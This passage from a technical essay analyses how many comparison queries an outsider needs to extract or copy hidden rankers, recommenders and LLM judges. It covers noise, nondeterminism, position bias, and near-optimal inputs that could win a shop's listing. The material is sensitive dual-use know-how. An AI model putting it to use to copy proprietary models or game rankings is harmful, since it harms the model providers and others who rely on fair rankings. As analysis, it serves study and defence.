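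(1/ε) · (d + log(1/δ))

is enough to predict all but a fraction ε of new pairs from that source, with a probability δ of failure. Fidelity on ordinary inputs can therefore be affordable even where the parameters are out of reach.

### What choosing the questions gains

An *active learner* is a learning algorithm that chooses which examples to get labels for. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that someone extracting a model does the same, with the hidden model supplying the labels. Some active learners can only choose from a collection of existing examples. In *query synthesis*, the learner can make up any input, as a customer of a prediction service usually can. If a query-synthesis learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ using q labels, then running it against the hidden model is an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence 1 − δ, as defined earlier. Any improvement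 in query-synthesis learning therefore also improves extraction.

To learn a linear classifier over d features to within error ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random labelled examples. A learner that chooses its examples needs only about d log(1/ε), under certain assumptions about the distribution of inputs. With 64 features and an error of 0.001, that is about 640 examples instead of 64,000, ignoring constants. Halving the error doubles the number of random examples needed but adds only about 64 chosen ones. The same results apply to linear rankers, because comparing a with b amounts to classifying a − b.

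Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested query synthesis on a 64-feature linear classifier of handwritten digits, using a version-space method by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The classifier returned only a predicted class, with no confidence value. The attack recovered the direction of the weights to within 0.0001 in 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. By the counting argument, any method needs at least about 840 one-bit answers to guarantee that precision, so 900 queries is close to the minimum.

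An outsider can still choose queries sensibly when a model has a curved boundary, although there is no simple set of weights to cut in half. To extract kernel support vector machines, which are one such type of model, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random inputs, sent only the one closest to their current surrogate's decision boundary, retrained the surrogate, and repeated. They report needing 5 to 224 times fewer queries than an earlier adaptive method by Tramèr and colleagues. The equivalent for a ranker would be to ask about the two items with the closest surrogate scores.

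Querying random pairs is especially inefficient when the outsider wants an exact ranking. In Jamieson and Nowak's setting, at least d particular comparisons form the sides of the cell that contains the reference point, and the outsider needs all of them. A random sample is unlikely to include them all unless it includes almost every pair. With 1,000 items in ten dimensions, an even chance of success requires at least 93 percent of all pairs, or about 466,000 queries, whereas the adaptive algorithm needs on the order of the 168-comparison bound.

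### Waiting for answers

The query count doesn't measure how long adaptive querying takes, since the outsider has to see some answers before choosing the next questions. Merge sort can run many merges in parallel, but each comparison within a merge depends on the previous one. Sorting 1,000 items this way can take 1,990 successive rounds of queries. If a service returned each batch of answers the next day, those rounds would take more than five years.

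In *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019) work out how many comparisons are needed when the number of rounds is fixed. With a single round, the outsider has to ask about every pair. Two neighbours in the ranking get the same results against every other item, so only a direct comparison shows which is higher. Even an outsider who only wants to identify the winner with certainty has to ask about every pair, because any pair left out might be the top two items.

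With 1,000 items, a second round cuts the number of comparisons to about an eighth of the one-round total. In the first round, the outsider picks some items at random as pivots and compares each with every other item. This sorts the remaining items into groups that lie between neighbouring pivots, and in the second round the outsider compares all the pairs within each group. With 30 pivots, each round takes about 29,500 comparisons. The total of 59,000 is still about seven times the counting bound.

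With r rounds, the number of comparisons grows like n^(1+1/r), ignoring logarithmic factors, so adding a second round reduces the count the most and each later round reduces it less. The outsider also needs fewer comparisons to find only the top k items in order. For a small k, such as ten, three rounds are enough to reduce the count to roughly n, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

### How much a ranked list is worth

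A ranked-list query returns far more than a comparison, but how much more depends on whether one counts pairs or bits. Suppose a recommender shows its top ten out of 3,000 films. The list gives the order of the 45 pairs within it and places each of its ten films above the other 2,990, which makes 45 + 29,900 = 29,945 pairs. But there are only 3,000 × 2,999 × … × 2,991 possible lists, so one list carries at most about 115 bits.

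| Answer | Pairs it puts in order | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 1 bit |
| Ranking of five documents | 10 | 6.9 bits |
| Top ten of 3,000 films | 29,945 | 115 bits |
| Full ranking of 3,000 films | 4,498,500 | 30,331 bits |

Most of those pairs are redundant. The nine pairs that put the ten films in order, plus the tenth film's wins over the 2,990 others, imply all 29,945. Even these 2,999 pairs carry fewer than 2,999 bits, because nobody could have picked them in advance. Once the outsider knows which film came tenth, its wins over the 2,990 others add no information.

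The 115 bits still understate how many comparisons a top-ten list replaces. The counting bound suggests that 116 might be enough, but the outsider needs at least 2,999, because every film except the winner has to lose at least once before it can be ruled out of first place. Most of those comparisons have a predictable result, so they provide much less than a bit each. A single top-ten query replaces them all, though later lists add less where they overlap with earlier ones.

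### Why covering the inputs costs the most

If the recommender also shows later pages, one user's complete ranking of all 3,000 films takes only 300 pages of ten to recover, close to the minimum of 263 lists that the information count allows. But a personalised recommender has a different order for each user, and a search engine has one for each query. If the order depends on a user's last five clicks, there are 3,000⁵ possible click histories, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

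The number of queries needed to recover many users' rankings depends on how much the users have in common. Suppose each user's ranking comes from a reference point in a ten-dimensional space where the outsider knows the positions of the films. By the counting bound, each new user then needs about 200 comparisons or at least two top-ten lists, so treating 10,000 users separately would take 2 million comparisons. If the reference point is instead a linear function of 20 known facts about the user, the outsider has to find only 20 × 10 = 200 numbers. Finding each to one part in 10,000 takes roughly 2,700 bits in total, however many users there are. The outsider can then work out a new user's ranking from the 20 facts without further queries.

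Real recommenders are seldom that simple. They typically use a neural network to turn a click history into a ranking, and no comparable query count is available for such a network. The outsider has to send enough varied histories to see how it behaves, since more lists from the same few users would add little.

Experiments on classifiers suggest how much good inputs matter. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) extracted image and text classifiers that returned only a predicted label. It drew its queries from public datasets in batches. For each batch, it started with the inputs whose labels the surrogate predicted with the least confidence, narrowed these to a varied selection, and kept those where the surrogate seemed most likely to differ from the hidden model. With about 1,000 to 8,500 queries, the surrogates reached 60 to 95 percent of the original models' accuracy. The public data didn't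 have to match the hidden model's training data closely, and in one case even the image categories differed. Karmakar and Basu report that attacks starting from random noise typically need almost a million queries before they begin to generate sensible inputs.

For a ranker, the counterpart of a public image collection would be a set of realistic search queries or click histories. Even a good set leaves some of the ranker's behavior untested. A shop's ranker might apply a special rule to one rare kind of search, and an outsider who never sends such a search will not find the rule. Jagielski and colleagues' networks that output zero almost everywhere are an extreme case of this problem.

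## How do noise and nondeterminism change the number of queries?

A single wrong answer can ruin an efficient search. In the earlier example, an outsider found a relevance weight of 0.7 by repeatedly halving the interval where it could lie. If the hidden model gets the first comparison wrong, which tests 0.5, the outsider searches between 0 and 0.5. All the later answers correctly indicate a higher weight, so the search closes in on 0.5 instead of 0.7. Jamieson and Nowak's ranking algorithm has a similar weakness because it infers most of its answers from a few real ones.

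One remedy for noise is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. This works if the hidden model errs at a fixed rate, say 10 percent on any pair, and its errors on repeated queries are independent. It also works under the Bradley–Terry model, where errors become more common as the two scores get closer. Repetition doesn't help with persistent noise, because the model gives the same answer each time a question is repeated.

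### The price of a majority vote

Suppose one item wins a share p of its comparisons with another, where p is above one half. In n independent repeats it wins np times on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The majority is right when the number of wins exceeds n/2. For that to happen 95 percent of the time, n/2 has to lie about 1.645 standard deviations below the average, which gives

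n ≈ 2.71 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

The outsider needs about 65 repeats at a win rate of 60 percent and about 6,800 at 51 percent. If the win rate p comes from a score difference Δ through the logistic function, then p − ½ is roughly Δ/4 for small differences. The number of repeats n is then roughly 10.8/Δ², so halving the difference quadruples the number of repeats.

This is a problem for the search for the relevance weight, because that search converges on near-ties. Suppose the score difference at a tested value t is 10 × (0.7 − t).

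| Value tested | Size of score difference | Favourite's win rate | Repeats for a 95% chance of the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
| 0.625 | 0.75 | 68% | 19 |
| 0.6875 | 0.125 | 53% | about 690 |

Halving the interval takes one query without noise, but with this noise each halving tends to take about four times as many queries as the one before.

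An outsider who writes their own inputs can need fewer queries by exaggerating the differences between them. If the score is linear, adding ten times as much relevance to one document and ten times as much freshness to the other makes the score difference ten times larger and cuts the number of repeats by a factor of about a hundred. This works only within the range of inputs the model accepts, and it doesn't help much when the inputs are essays.

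### Sorting with unreliable answers

Merge sort needs up to 8,977 comparisons to put 1,000 items in order. Suppose the right item wins each comparison 60 percent of the time, so each comparison is repeated and decided by majority vote. If each vote were right 95 percent of the time, about 450 votes would be wrong. For a 95 percent chance that every vote is right, each can have at most about a 1 in 180,000 chance of being wrong. That takes about 470 repeats per comparison, or about 4.2 million queries in total.

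Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, showed how to avoid many of these extra comparisons. They assume that each answer is wrong independently, with a probability below some fixed level under one half. Q is the chance of failure that the outsider will accept. Up to constant factors, the number of comparisons needed is as follows.

| Task with N items | Without errors | With errors |
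|---|---|---|
| Find an item's place in a sorted list | log N | log(N/Q) |
| Find the best item | N | N log(1/Q) |
| Find the Kth best item (K up to N/2) | N | N log(K/Q) |
| Sort all items | N log N | N log(N/Q) |

For a fixed Q, sorting with errors takes only a constant factor more queries than sorting without them, whereas voting on every comparison adds another factor of log N. Sorting without the votes takes fewer queries because it corrects mistakes after they happen instead of preventing every one. When looking for an item's place in a sorted list, the outsider can keep checking it against both ends of the current interval. If an answer puts the item outside, they go back to the previous, wider interval. A mistake then usually adds a few queries but does not ruin the search.

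Information theory sets a limit on how far the cost can fall. An answer that is wrong with probability e carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. That is 0.53 bits at a 10 percent error rate and 0.029 bits at 40 percent. The counting bound for 1,000 items therefore rises from 8,530 comparisons to roughly 16,000 in the first case and 290,000 in the second. The second figure is far below the 4.2 million queries that voting would take.

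Finding the best item takes fewer comparisons because most mistakes don't affect which item wins. Feige and colleagues compare one of their methods to the NBA championship. The items pair off for a single game, the winners play three games in the next round, then five, and so on. With 1,024 items this takes 3,049 comparisons, about three times as many as without errors. The shortest matches are in the early rounds, which have hundreds of matches but only one involving the best item. If the best item wins 90 percent of its games, it wins the tournament about 86 percent of the time, and longer matches raise that figure. But the result assumes a fixed error rate. If the runner-up is almost as good as the winner, telling them apart can take more comparisons than the rest of the tournament.

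### Leaving near-ties unresolved

An outsider who wants only an approximate ranking does not need to resolve near-ties. Suppose 1,000 items have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the hidden model follows the Bradley–Terry model. Neighbours differ by about 0.01, so a reliable vote on one neighbouring pair takes over 100,000 repeats. If the outsider leaves every pair closer than 0.5 unresolved, no vote needs more than about 43 repeats. The unresolved pairs make up just under 10 percent of the total, and guessing gets half of them right, so the surrogate can still order about 95 percent of all pairs correctly.

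*Sorting and selection with imprecise comparisons* (2015) studies a harsher version of the problem, in which answers are reliable only when two items differ by more than a "just noticeable difference". Below that threshold, the answer can be arbitrary. Comparing every pair and counting wins gives the best possible accuracy, but another method gives the same guarantee for n items with 4n^(3/2) comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is about 126,000 comparisons instead of 499,500.

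### When asking again repeats the mistake

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) assumes that the noise is entirely persistent. The answer for each pair never changes and is correct with probability at least ½ + γ, independently of the answers for other pairs.

No method can then be expected to recover the exact order of a long list, because only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours ranks higher. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, the answers for about 100 of the 999 neighbouring pairs in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and the outsider cannot tell which ones.

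The outsider can still get close by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest answers. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, the items' distances from their true places add up to a total that grows only in proportion to n, so the average item is off by a bounded number of places however long the list is. The worst item is off by on the order of log n places. The number of comparisons needed to find such an order is proportional to n log n, with a constant that gets large as γ approaches zero.

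The number of pairs in the wrong order is at most the sum of the items' distances from their correct places. If the items in a list of 1,000 were off by five places on average, at most 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs would be wrong, or about 1 percent. Comparing an item with many others reduces ordering errors that repeating one comparison can't.

Extra comparisons cancel out a judge's mistakes only if those mistakes don't all point the same way. A judge that overrates long replies will do so whatever it compares them with, so someone querying it will recover an order that includes the bias.

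Persistent errors also make copying the hidden model's answers a different goal from copying its underlying order. If 10 percent of its answers contradict that order and never change, a surrogate that reproduces the order perfectly has a fidelity of only 90 percent. To do better, it has to reproduce the errors too. The outsider can learn errors that follow no pattern only by querying each affected pair, but if the errors have a common cause, such as length, the surrogate can learn that cause from a sample.

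### Why answers change at temperature zero

Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of scored candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score and the output should always be the same.

The reason starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

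In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation users see in outputs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together and splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how busy the server is, so the output seems to them to vary at random.

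Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19 percent. In all 62, the scores of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05. Running the text alone twice gave identical results.

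A judge that replies with a single token will therefore rarely change its verdict for this reason. One that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to, because an early change affects everything after it. In tests on school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 percent of a model's complete replies differed somewhere between the two batch sizes, though a difference in wording need not change the conclusion.

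Repeats of a query are also not independent. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same error statistics, which suggests to the researchers that the model switches between a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic. An outsider who sends 100 repeats while the server is quiet may get the same calculation 100 times, and the majority-vote formula will then overstate the result's reliability.

Some services let the user fix a *seed*, the number that determines the random choices made at higher temperatures. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions, among thousands of replies requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds.

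*Batch-invariant* computation removes this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. It was also slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the fast calculation and checks its output against a deterministic one.

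If the judge is batch-invariant and runs at temperature zero, an outsider needs to ask each question only once, because it will always get the same answer. But this also means that repeating a question can't correct a mistake or show how close the comparison was.

### How often judges disagree with themselves

At higher temperatures, sampling adds far more variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two replies to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority for that question. The median across questions was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20 percent on eight questions.

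If every question had a 13.6 percent error rate, three repeats would give the right majority about 95 percent of the time. Yagubyan found that reaching that level took 11 repeats on average, because a few closely matched pairs needed many more. The figure of 11 may be too low, since it measures agreement with the majority of the same 50 trials. For a pair with a true win rate of 51 percent, 50 trials pick the right favourite only slightly more than half the time. An outsider can use fewer queries by stopping when the first few answers agree.

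These pairs were deliberately close, which makes the judges look less reliable than they would on ordinary pairs. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two replies, so some of the disagreement may come from position bias. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Rewording the prompt is also not equivalent to repeating the same prompt, because a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of the cases tested, which covered ten questions and both judges.

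Other measurements vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions and replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a group of cheaper models grading essays at temperature zero had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single reading. For the 11 judges in that comparison, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 caused 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeats.

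A highly reliable judge can still have position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. To test for bias, they showed each judge pairs of replies in both orders, taken from the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench. A judge without position bias would pick the first reply half the time. The table shows how far six of the judges were from half.

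| Judge | Position bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The two most biased judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated tests.

Cyclic preferences also seem to have little to do with random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models' verdicts on single pairs were and how far their verdicts departed from any consistent ranking. On the harder of two sets of questions, the smaller model's ranking score (higher is worse) was 5.95 at temperature 0.1 and 5.98 at 0.9. Its instability score was 0.379 at both. Such averages could stay level while individual verdicts changed, but if random sampling were the main cause, both scores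 should have risen with temperature. This makes chance a less complete explanation for the cycles found in the studies described earlier.

### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair twice and swap the order. Suppose reply A's true advantage over B is Δ and whichever reply comes first gets a bonus b. In log-odds, A's advantage is

Δ + b when A comes first, and Δ − b when B comes first.

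The average of the two log-odds is Δ, so the bonus cancels. With Δ = 0.4 and b = 1, A wins 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 35 percent when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.4, or a win rate of 60 percent. Averaging the percentages gives 58 percent, which still puts A ahead but slightly understates its lead.

Swapping the order does not cancel a bias towards some feature of the content, because that bias applies to the reply in either position. Suppose the judge also penalises A by 0.6 for being short. The log-odds for A become 0.8 when it comes first and −1.2 when it comes second, which average −0.2. B is then the favourite, however many times the outsider swaps the order. The position bonus cancels only if it is the same for both replies. If A gains 1 from coming first and B gains only 0.5, averaging leaves a bias of 0.25 in A's favour.

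A bias can help the outsider learn about the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict whenever a query is repeated, and adds a fixed bonus of 1 to the first reply's score. If reply A wins in both orders, its score is more than 1 point higher than the other reply's. If the first reply wins in both orders, the two scores are within 1 point of each other. An equally consistent judge with no bias would reveal only which score was higher.

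Developers can also reduce position bias through training. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which rewards a judge only when it picks the better reply in both orders. The paper also describes a judge trained to grade one reply at a time, so the order of the replies can't affect its grades.

Some services return probabilities, which can replace repeated queries and also help break ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o grade replies from 1 to 9. When they took the most likely grade for each reply, they got ties on 17 percent of pairs in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners. The probability-weighted average grade picked the right winner in 72 percent of those ties.

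These probabilities can be misleading if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. Wang and colleagues found that explanations made the grades much less spread out, because the explanation had already fixed one line of reasoning. The outsider then sees how certain the verdict is given that explanation, but not how often a different explanation would have led to a different verdict.

### Randomness, updates and personalisation

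All these calculations assume that the hidden model stays the same. A provider may replace the model behind a service, edit its standing instructions or store its numbers less precisely. More repeats don't correct for this *drift*, because they average the old model's answers with the new one's. Even an unchanged model can behave differently on another system. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that copies of the same open model have performed differently at different providers. Differences in prompt format, numerical precision and software could explain this.

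To tell drift from randomness, the outsider can send the same control questions at the start and end of the study. Drift can change the win rates, while random variation leaves them roughly the same. With only one control pair, the outsider needs about 385 repeats in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 60 to 50 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Using many control pairs together is more practical, particularly at temperature zero, where most verdicts should not change.

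An outsider who shows every pair in one order in January and in the other order in March can't distinguish position bias from the effect of a model update in February. Mixing the two orders throughout the study avoids this problem.

Personalisation can look like noise when the outsider pools answers from several users. Suppose film A ranks above film B in 60 percent of the answers. The recommender may be ordering the films at random, with a 60 percent chance of putting A first for any user, or it may always put A first for 60 percent of users and B first for the rest. The outsider can distinguish these cases by repeating the query for the same user with the same history. If the order varies, more repeats improve the estimate, but if it stays the same, the outsider needs to learn which facts about the user determine it.

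### Does nondeterminism protect a model?

Batching offers almost no protection against extraction because it changes few choices, all of them near-ties. Sampling offers more, but it increases the number of queries only moderately for the judges tested so far. If each answer were independently wrong 13.6 percent of the time, it would carry about 0.43 bits, and the minimum number of comparisons would be about 2.3 times what it is without noise.

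An outsider training a surrogate may not need to repeat queries. If the hidden score depends on 64 features, answers about a thousand different pairs all help estimate the same 64 weights, and independent errors tend to cancel in the fit. Spending the thousand queries on one pair would settle a single inequality. Random answers also reveal the sizes of score differences, which exact answers do not.

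Noise gives better protection against an outsider who needs high precision. The 900-query attack on the digit classifier, for example, relied on correct answers very close to the boundary between classes. If wrong answers become more common near the boundary, the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error, as in the search for the relevance weight, instead of logarithmically.

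Unlike noise, stable bias is part of the behaviour that a surrogate is meant to copy. A surrogate can represent a uniform position bonus with a single extra number, b. About 2,000 independent answers are enough to measure, to within 2 percentage points, how often a judge like Qwen 3 8B picks the reply in its favoured position, and the outsider can reuse answers collected for other purposes. The essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters* were also consistent in how harshly they marked. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the average grade by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 judges. A surrogate should copy that harshness too. These reliability studies show that the biases are stable enough to learn, but they don't measure how well a surrogate learns them.

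Random noise limits the fidelity that anyone can measure. If a judge picks one item in a pair 86.4 percent of the time, a surrogate that always picks that item agrees with the judge 86.4 percent of the time, and no surrogate can do better on that pair. Two runs of the judge agree only 76.5 percent of the time (0.864² + 0.136²). One therefore needs to know how often the hidden model agrees with itself before treating a fidelity of 80 percent as a failed extraction.

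## How many comparisons does it take to find a near-best input?

A seller who only wants first place in a shop's listing needs an *approximate optimum*, an input whose hidden score is within ε of the best possible. Finding one can take far fewer queries than copying the ranking.

If every answer is correct, finding the best of n items takes n − 1 comparisons. The outsider keeps track of the best item so far, compares it with each remaining item in turn, and replaces it whenever it loses. This is the minimum, because each of the other n − 1 items must lose at least once. For 1,000 items, finding the best takes 999 comparisons, while ranking them all with merge sort takes up to 8,977.

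If any item in the top 1 percent will do, the number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. A random sample of 299 items contains at least one from the top 1 percent about 95 percent of the time, and 298 comparisons find the best item in the sample. Ranking a catalogue of a million items would take at least 18 million comparisons. But an item in the top 1 percent may still score far below the best one, and comparisons don't show how far. To find an item that scores close to the best, the outsider has to know something about how the score changes from one input to the next.

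### Searching along a line

The simplest useful assumption is that the score has a single peak. Suppose the seller can vary the length of a product description, and the hidden score rises until some ideal length and then falls. Let 0 be the shortest description allowed and 1 the longest. The seller compares descriptions at 0.382 and 0.618. If 0.618 wins, the peak must lie above 0.382, so the seller can discard all lengths below 0.382. If 0.382 wins, the seller can discard all lengths above 0.618.

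Either way, the remaining interval is 0.618 times as long as before. The winning input is already in the right place for the next comparison, so each further step needs only one new input. This method is called *golden-section search*. Fifteen comparisons shrink the interval to 0.618¹⁵ (about 0.0007) of its original length.

Recovering the whole ranking would take many more comparisons than finding the peak, even in this simple case. With 1,000 possible lengths and a single peak, the worst length must be at one end of the range, the next worst at one end of what is left, and so on. That allows 2⁹⁹⁹ orders, so recovering the right one takes at least 999 comparisons, compared with about 15 to find the peak.

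If the score has two peaks, though, the search can discard the higher one at the first step and end at the lower one with no sign of the error.

### Searching in many dimensions

Most inputs have more than one feature to adjust. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) worked out how many comparisons the search takes in that case. They minimise a function instead of maximising one, as most of this literature does, so f(x) here is the *shortfall* of input x, the best possible score minus the score of x. The aim is to get f(x) down to ε.

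They assume that f is shaped like a bowl. For any inputs x and y with d features,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (τ/2)|y − x|²,

|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|,

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes in each feature. The first condition is *strong convexity*, and it means that the bowl curves upward by at least τ in every direction. The second means that it never curves by more than L. A bowl like this has only one lowest point and no flat regions where a search could stall.

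The answers may be wrong. The hidden model picks the better of x and y with probability at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)}.

Here κ describes how quickly the answers become unreliable as two inputs get closer in score, μ sets the strength of that effect, and δ₀ caps the guaranteed reliability for easy pairs. If κ is 1, the guarantee doesn't depend on the gap in score, and the error rate stays below a fixed level under one half, even for near-ties. If κ is 2, the model's advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the gap, as it does in the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models.

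Their algorithm reduces the problem to a series of searches along lines:

1. Start from any input and pick one of the d features at random.
2. Vary only that feature, and use comparisons to find two values with the best one between them.
3. Keep halving the interval between them until it is short enough.
4. Move to the value found, pick another feature at random, and repeat.

Each round reduces the expected shortfall by a factor of about 1 − τ/(4dL), apart from a small error from the line search. With ten features, τ = 1, L = 2, an initial shortfall of 1 and error-free answers, the paper's formulas guarantee that the expected shortfall reaches a target of 0.01 within about 420 rounds of at most 46 comparisons each, or about 19,500 comparisons in total. Reducing the target to 0.0001 raises the total only to about 47,000.

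When the answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each comparison until one input is clearly favoured. This could go on forever if the two inputs had equal scores, so the algorithm tests several points along the search line. If two of three equally spaced points tie, strong convexity ensures that the third point's score differs from theirs by some minimum amount, so at least one useful comparison always has a clear answer.

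The paper also proves a minimum number of comparisons that any method needs. It considers a case where the outsider already knows that the optimum is at one of at least 2^(d/8) places, and shows that each noisy answer gives little information about which one. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a shortfall of ε, leaving out constant factors and, for κ above 1, logarithmic factors.

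| Noise | No method can use fewer than | The algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate (κ = 1) | d log(1/ε) | d log²(1/ε) |
| Error rate grows near ties (κ > 1) | d / ε^(2κ−2) | d · (d/ε)^(2κ−2) |
| Bradley–Terry or Thurstone (κ = 2) | d / ε² | d³ / ε² |

When κ is 1, each extra digit of accuracy adds to the number of comparisons needed, but when κ is 2, it multiplies that number by a hundred. Doubling the number of features at least doubles the comparisons needed, and when κ is 2, the number the algorithm uses goes up eightfold. For ten features and a target of 0.01, the last row gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million comparisons, and the paper leaves open where in that range the true number lies.

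Jamieson and colleagues also considered an outsider who receives numerical scores with random noise added. The error then falls no faster than √(d/T) after T queries, which is the same dependence on T as for comparisons with κ = 2. So if a model's scores are noisy anyway, replacing them with comparisons does not change how quickly the number of queries needed grows as the outsider demands more accuracy.

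### Finding the way uphill

Changing one feature at a time is slow when the best move changes several together. An outsider can instead find the direction in which the score improves fastest, which is opposite to the gradient of f. A single comparison between x and a nearby input shows roughly whether f rises or falls from x toward that input.

Because the function curves, the answer can be wrong about whether the path goes up or down. Over a step of length s, curvature can change the shortfall by at most Ls²/2 from what the slope alone predicts, so the answer can be wrong only if the slope is shallower than Ls/2. A smaller step therefore gives a more reliable answer, provided that the hidden model compares close pairs correctly.

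Over a small enough region, the score is nearly linear, with the gradient as its weights. The outsider can recover the gradient's direction much as they recovered the ratio of the relevance and freshness weights. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with d features, finding the direction to within ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, and that no method can do better. For 64 features and an error of 0.0001, that is about 850 comparisons, ignoring constants.

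The number of comparisons needed to check a guessed direction does not depend on d, the number of features. But the published test uses about 3,500, so it saves comparisons only when d is large.

Comparisons don't reveal the scale of the score, so they don't show how steep the slope is. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work here because it takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) uses only the slope's direction. Its method in effect compares two nearby inputs that differ in a random direction and takes a small step towards the winner. Any one step may be almost sideways, but the steps point downhill on average.

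The outsider can also track the region where the optimum could still be. If f is convex, each gradient direction rules out everything on the uphill side of the current input. Methods that do this are called *cutting-plane* methods, and they resemble halving the version space for a linear score.

In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) compare how many queries these approaches need when all the answers are correct. They measure the accuracy by A = LR²/ε, where L bounds the bowl's curvature and R bounds the distance from the starting input to the optimum. A larger A means a stricter target. The bowl has to be convex, but it may be flat in places. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

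| Method | Comparisons | With d = 64 and A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method (also assumes a bounded set of inputs) | d⁴ | 16.8 million |
| Fixed-length steps along the gradient direction | dA | 64,000 |
| Cutting planes | d² | 4,100 |
| Richtárik and Mahran | d√A | 2,000 |

The second and third results come from a 2024 note by Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li, which Tao and colleagues have since incorporated into their paper. Zhang and Li asked whether comparisons could support *accelerated* methods, which speed up gradient descent by using the directions of earlier steps. This wasn't obviously possible, because the usual accelerated methods require the steepness of the slope.

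Richtárik and Mahran's method avoids this by searching. In each round, it estimates the gradient direction and finds the best input along it. It adds that direction to a running total of the earlier ones, then finds the best input on the plane through the starting point, the current input and the running total. All of these searches use only comparisons. If each search were exact, √(2A) rounds would be enough (45 in the example). The logarithms in the full bound multiply the last figure in the table by more than ten, before any constants.

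An outsider who sees exact numerical scores also needs on the order of d√A queries, and for A between 32 and d² no method can do better. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries by only logarithmic factors. An optimiser needs a direction for its next step, and one-bit answers are enough to find one. To copy the digit classifier, by contrast, Tramèr and colleagues needed a hundred times as many queries without confidence values as with them.

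According to *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), sending m comparisons in parallel each round cuts the number of rounds by a factor of m, as long as m is at most d, and this is the best possible improvement. The total number of comparisons stays about the same.

### What near-ties do to the search

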